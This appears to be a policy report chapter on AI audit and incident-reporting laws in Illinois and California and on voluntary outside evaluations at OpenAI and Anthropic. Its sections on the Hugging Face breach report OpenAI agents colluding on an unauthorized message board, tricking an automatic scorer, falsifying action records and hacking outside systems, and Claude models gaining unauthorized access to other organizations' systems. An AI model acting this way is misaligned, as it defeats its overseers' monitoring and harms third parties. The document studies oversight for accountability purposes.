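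The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Project 2025 And Admin Actions Worsening Fair Affordable Housing Crisis* (2026) lists weaker protection from unfair algorithms among the effects of the administration's actions. The Alliance is a committed advocate that sued Facebook before the 2019 settlement, but the government's own orders also make the direction of federal policy clear. The Fair Housing Act is still in force. The 2022 settlement released Meta only from claims that existed when it took effect, and the Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same practices ended with the settlement's term, so a later administration could bring a new case about more recent ads.

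States have shown that they can win far more money. In August 2026, 29 states reached a settlement with Meta over allegations that Facebook and Instagram had addicted and harmed children. Meta will make major changes to both services and pay as much as $17.1 billion, almost 150,000 times the housing penalty (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). That case did not concern discrimination, but many states have their own fair housing laws. A state that used one against an ad delivery system would need experts who could negotiate a measure like variance, and it could ask that the measure count people instead of impressions.

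## Audit laws for frontier AI in Illinois and California

While federal agencies retreated, several states passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. Two months later, California adopted two laws about AI auditors but did not require any developer to use an auditor.

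### The transparency laws they build on

Both states built on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) says that few state bills have addressed potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI and that SB 53 was the first of them to become law. The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they plan to reduce such risks, and to report certain safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's amended RAISE Act follows nearly the same model.

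SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding but assigns nobody to check whether the company keeps them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, though an engineer inside an AI company knows far more about possible violations than a rejected job applicant does.

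Illinois lawmakers added an audit to this model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that Illinois generally took the stricter version where the two older laws differed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
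|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or less in urgent cases | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

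### Which companies and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The Act requires the framework and the audit only from "large" developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train an equally powerful model without needing an auditor.

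The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

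A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased models against theft. Another subject is the risk from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight by people or software.

### What the auditor checks

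Law firms describe the new duty differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it an annual compliance audit. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law requires, rather than whether a model is dangerous, as a safety audit would.

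The text of the Act supports Latham & Watkins's reading. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which requires developers to write and follow a framework, publish a report when releasing a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

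In practice the two kinds of audit overlap. If a company promises in its framework to test a model for bioweapons knowledge, the auditor has to examine that test to know whether the company kept its promise. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model, and it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

The company also writes most of the audit criteria. Suppose one developer's framework promises that 20 biologists will each spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from every new model, but the company stops them after 150 hours to meet a launch date. A second developer promises "appropriate expert testing" and has two employees try for an afternoon. The auditor would probably report a deviation at the first company and could find that the second complied, even though its testing was far worse.

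Illinois has developers audited against their own promises, which gives them a reason to make those promises vague. Auditors of large platforms in the EU face the same problem when they accept a platform's own benchmarks. An Illinois developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication offers some protection because journalists and competitors can compare the two versions, but the Act doesn't let any official reject the change.

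### The auditor's independence, access and report

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an audit firm could also sell the developer advice or model testing. The Act also does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm. No state body accredits the auditors or rechecks their work, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly reports that a client complied.

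Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. The audit firm must also have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, and few firms have that experience.

The rules on evidence are better, because the auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require auditors to read the documents on its premises, and may forbid them to take notes or copies. These precautions make sense for bioweapons test results, but they make it harder for auditors to document their findings and for anyone else to review the audit later.

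The auditor's report states whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor might find, for example, that the head of safety had no power to delay a launch. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

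The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

### Who sees the full report

The company decides what to redact and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, but nobody is assigned to check whether the redaction was necessary.

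State officials receive the same redacted report. The Act lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency request access to it "with redactions", but DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full text. The drafters apparently expected officials to have full copies sometimes, because another section exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests.

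The attorney general could probably obtain the full report during an investigation or lawsuit. But officials need a reason to investigate, and that reason might be in a passage the company has removed. Giving officials the right to read every report in full, under the same security rules as the auditor, would fix this without publishing any secrets.

### A penalty of at most 0.6 percent

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making materially false statements, not reporting an incident and not following the company's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so people harmed by a model have to rely on their rights under other laws, which the Act leaves intact.

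A $3 million fine is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and 0.015 percent for a company with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of revenue, which would be $600 million for the larger company, or 200 times as much.

If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a developer that cared only about money could skip its first audit and pay a penalty of at most $1 million. Skipping the second could bring a penalty of up to $3 million, so the audit might be cheaper. Even the higher penalty would be too small to prevent other violations. If launching a model two weeks early is worth $30 million, a company gains by cutting short the tests it promised, even if it is certain to be caught. But the Act does not say how to count violations, and a court that counted each missed test separately could impose a much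 larger total.

Publicly refusing to hire an auditor would also damage a company's reputation with customers and lawmakers, so the largest developers will probably get audited. A bad finding is less certain to make them change anything expensive.

The Act charges large developers fees to cover the state's costs of administering it, so enforcement does not have to compete with other state programs for funding. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with the Act if the federal law has equivalent requirements for audits and incident reports. Congress could also override the state laws.

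### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, after legislators had substantially changed both. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but the summary above it still describes a state AI safety commission that legislators had removed.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of its clients' control. It must also set up procedures to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentations in its audit reports. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety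 experts will advise on the standards. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. Its final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

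Registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on a client if another relationship would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under review. An audit report must describe its own limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, so even readers of a clean report could see what the auditor never examined. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for 10 years.

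An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired by an AI company could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job the day after finishing.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

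Registration is much weaker than a license because auditors do not have to pass a test of competence. They supply only their contact details, a description of their services, their procedures and any certificates they hold. At a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. The IVO criteria are due a year before the registry opens, and this partly addresses the objection, but ordinary registered auditors will not have to meet them.

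Under the final text of SB 813, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. An article on the California State Senate website accurately describes the two laws as infrastructure for a "voluntary third-party review system". California will therefore supervise auditors that frontier developers do not have to use, while Illinois requires audits without supervising the auditors.

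### A market for verification

The idea behind SB 813 was originally more ambitious. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of the bill. Fathom wants governments to choose the outcomes they want and license private organizations to verify them. These organizations would compete to develop better tests. They could pay engineers more than a public agency can, and when a new model made a test obsolete, they could change it in weeks, whereas a legislature might need years.

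CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft of the bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have submitted a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and "malign persuasion" at an acceptable level. The body would then have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any model that stopped meeting its requirements.

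Certification would have been voluntary, but if someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. If criminals had used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital had sued the developer, the hospital could have tried to rebut the presumption, but most of the evidence would have been in the files of the developer and the certifier. The failed Connecticut bill on algorithmic discrimination had a similar presumption.

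Competition among verifiers is the other weakness. If developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can attract clients with better tests or, like a lenient emissions testing station, with easier ones. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's designation, but it would first have to detect the problem, perhaps by repeating some of the tests. A market could work if the state assigned verifiers to developers, but the verifiers would then no longer compete for clients.

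Legislators dropped the presumption. A later version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, included a state commission and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. Legislators removed both the commission and the standards. Under the final law, a company's audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is fairer to injured people but weakens developers' main reason to volunteer for an audit. An audit mandate like the one in Illinois would make that incentive unnecessary.

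Virginia is considering a stricter approach. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a 2026 law orders a state commission to study IVOs and recommend legislation to license them. The Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Why the Hugging Face breach went unreported

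When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for half a year. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, not from a report to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, trace this to the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It has four categories:

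- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

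The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last category could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test they escaped from was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception, so that exception probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena considered the question open, but a California emergency services official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

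Under the first category, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt as a result. This applies even if a foreign government steals the weights of the most powerful model in the world.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a company has no duty to report until it knows facts that only an investigation might establish. It may take a long investigation to learn whether a model deceived its developer, but reports are meant to start such investigations. When an incident is reportable, the company has to provide little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report theft of a model or loss of control even if no one is injured, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would also let agencies update the definition of a reportable incident,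 demand details and require regular reports on models that companies use only internally.

A lower threshold would produce more reports, many of them trivial. Arnold and Llerena answer that brief reports take little effort and that less urgent cases could have longer deadlines.

The Illinois audit would have helped only partly. The auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed its own framework for internal models, including its precautions against a model evading oversight. If the framework contained specific promises about test environments, a yearly audit might have exposed the weak ones before the breach. But the auditor would not have been required to check whether OpenAI reported the incident.

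Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November. They argue that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and verify their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so the report draws on people close to the system it assesses.

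The argument for gathering evidence before writing stricter rules is reasonable, since nobody knows which rules will suit the models of 2028. But SB 53 can produce that evidence only if companies must report events like the Hugging Face breach and someone checks what they disclose.

### California sues under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under state laws that are not specific to AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither that report nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face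 hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI built dangerous models without proper safeguards, disregarded warning signs and deceived the public about how it handles safety. The company had told the public about only 27 cases where agents escaped its control in tests, according to the complaint, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. If the allegation is accurate, investigators learned of far more incidents in a few weeks than the company had published.

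The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, but 200 violations by each of the two defendants would add up to the same amount, and a court might count many more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could come to much more than the penalties. The court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which SB 53's fines alone cannot require.

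Broad laws like these can apply to events that no legislator foresaw, but OpenAI could not look up in advance exactly how secure a test environment had to be. The court may take years to decide. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Even if Bonta wins, the order will bind only OpenAI.

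## Voluntary outside scrutiny at frontier AI companies

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach although no law required it to, three months before California sued the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited evaluators to work inside their offices, and six companies have made commitments to the White House that include hiring an auditor. Some of these outsiders have read material that legally required audits of AI have rarely covered. But the companies still decide what outsiders may examine and can remove parts of what the outsiders write.

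### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, study the agents' behavior. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, just over six weeks after the events it covers.

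The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because the first data had gaps and OpenAI twice invited them back. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI paid for the AI models that the investigators used to search the transcripts, a cost METR put at about $400,000.

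The two sides had agreed in advance to limit the inquiry to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, mostly between July 7 and 13, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary under the same title. The agreement excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

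Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their actions, though the examples the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

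An unreleased model carried out most of this activity. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under slightly different instructions.

The investigators also had too little time to read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyze them. The main one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation. In one case, an AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators caught the omission and found no sign that it was intentional. But an investigation that depends on models closely related to those under investigation would be much less reliable if the models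 doing the analysis were hiding something.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI simultaneously published its own account, based partly on the inquiry. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims, so METR's involvement did not mean it endorsed the account.

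Greenblatt thinks OpenAI set an excellent precedent by sharing the raw reasoning with METR. That seems fair, since no law gave METR a right to see any of it. But the review excluded questions that an enforcement agency would most want to answer. METR could establish why agents joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them. California's attorney general did not need OpenAI's agreement to ask about safeguards or other incidents.

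Even before it published these findings, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, as The Decoder reported at the time. Ideally, in METR's view, independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them.

### The incident that Anthropic had missed

Outside scrutiny can also help before outsiders have read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

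Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, employees assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

The episode suggests that companies look harder when they know someone will check, though Anthropic might have found the gap anyway. The episode also shows how much an outsider depends on the company's search. If Anthropic had sent METR only the transcripts from its first scan, METR would have had no easy way to know that others existed.

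### Anthropic's resident evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors followed.

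On October 15, Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six people from METR received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

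Giving an outside evaluator a desk and a login at an AI company goes well beyond METR's earlier work with the industry. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to study how agents might misbehave inside the companies. METR had a fixed list of things to examine, whereas an embedded evaluator can follow up on something unexpected without first asking for a new document.

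Outside evaluators of AI companies have less power than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff for the job, and not enough independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

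Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings answers part of the criticism. The objection about personal ties still stands. METR avoids the usual financial conflict of interest by refusing payment, but friendship can also make an evaluator lenient. The best evidence on whether this has happened is what METR has written about Anthropic.

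### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

METR's first major test came five days after the announcement, though under the old terms. In August, Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did turn out to be misaligned. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

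*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that section. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

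Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

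METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, the successor might not be. A newspaper could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic and still leave readers unaware that METR had rejected much of the company's argument.

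The review also shows that private access can change an outside reviewer's assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

### More access, more redactions

On November 5, METR published two more reports, this time based on extensive private data, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI could improve itself with little human help, its abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

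The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by disclosing that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

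Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR had seen a single report, but redacted a great deal from the November review, for which METR had seen much more. This is understandable, because the best evidence of how a company does its research is often a trade secret. But as METR sees more of that evidence, outsiders can check less of its reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. A second opinion would be useful here because, as METR wrote, much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

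Cotra (of the OpenAI inquiry) had worried about this in September, in a post that does not speak for METR. The post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature because companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test just because training taught it how to pass. Cotra thinks safety standards cannot develop out of judgments that other researchers cannot examine.

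The reports were useful despite the redactions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's findings on acceleration raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR couldn't order Anthropic to do anything, but it gave evidence to people who might change the law.

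### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
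|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Its own findings, with narrow redactions and no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Its own findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees tell it |
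| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | One report, with no results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

As the table shows, "embedded" now covers a wide range of arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little assurance. METR has more freedom. Within the chosen training run, it can set its own priorities, experiment on versions of the model saved during training, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

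Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been off for three weeks, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

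The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, and a good auditor would look for a second source anyway, but the most useful tips are often about things that left no record. OpenAI has also approved certain staff in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an engineer with doubts about a safeguard might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

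Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public description of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a group from the board of the foundation that oversees the company.

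Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because an unreleased model caused most of the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce had discovered that model's tendencies under these terms, the public would not have learned of them from its report. The committee will receive the complete findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them, but the committee is still part of the organization Transluce is examining.

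Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

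By early December, Apollo Research had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. It is a good sign that Apollo could make this public. If its final reports are inconclusive, though, the absence of a bad finding would not be evidence that the models are safe.

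### The White House accord

OpenAI presented the four agreements as a way to keep commitments it made in a September accord between the White House and six companies. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise from the same month. Citing only the accord may lead people to judge OpenAI by the weaker promise.

In December, the accord gained deadlines for hiring an auditor and holding board reviews, but not for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on the last permitted day, spend a year negotiating what the auditor may see, and still have met the hiring deadline.

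There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no authority is responsible for enforcing them. Concern for its reputation and the prospect of stricter legislation from Congress still give a company some reason to comply. If a company falsely told the public that it had kept its commitments, a state might sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI. A company that openly abandoned the accord would be harder to punish.

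### How well the case for voluntary scrutiny holds up

Supporters of voluntary arrangements have three good arguments. Such arrangements can start quickly, they can give outsiders access to evidence that a legislature would not know to ask for, and they let everyone learn what works before legislators write the rules into law.

The inquiry at OpenAI supports the argument about speed. METR published its findings before California opened its investigation, while the first audit reports under the Illinois law may not appear until late 2028. The inquiry was fast partly because it left out difficult questions. A slower inquiry into OpenAI's safeguards might have been more useful to the public, but the quick one did not stop anyone from conducting it.

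The argument about access is also partly right. The auditors of large platforms in the EU have a legal right to data, staff and premises, yet several of them hardly tested the algorithms they were auditing. METR's investigators had no such right, but they read the private reasoning of more than a thousand agents. This may be because METR and Transluce are research nonprofits that want to know how these models behave, whereas an accounting firm is mainly trying to complete an audit that will withstand criticism. A legal right to evidence is of little use to an auditor who is not curious, but METR, despite its curiosity, did not get access to the model behind the breach.

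Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. There is little sign of this so far. METR's October review was blunt, and OpenAI chose METR again after the August report had shown that the attack was far larger than people thought. But both companies were under unusual public pressure to appear open, so these cases are weak evidence of how evaluators and companies will act when a finding could delay a profitable model and few people are paying attention.

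The most lasting benefit of voluntary scrutiny may be what people learn from it. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all secured the right to tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Legislators could easily copy this right into law. California's new law already requires registered auditors to report material gaps in their access, and a law could go further by making companies justify each refusal of access to an official who can overrule it.

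Voluntary schemes don't cover companies that choose to stay out of them. METR's study in early 2026 covered four developers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have announced embedded evaluators on this scale. Both companies had to disclose embarrassing incidents during the summer. A developer that had hidden similar incidents would have faced less pressure to admit outside evaluators.

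## How much access an auditor needs

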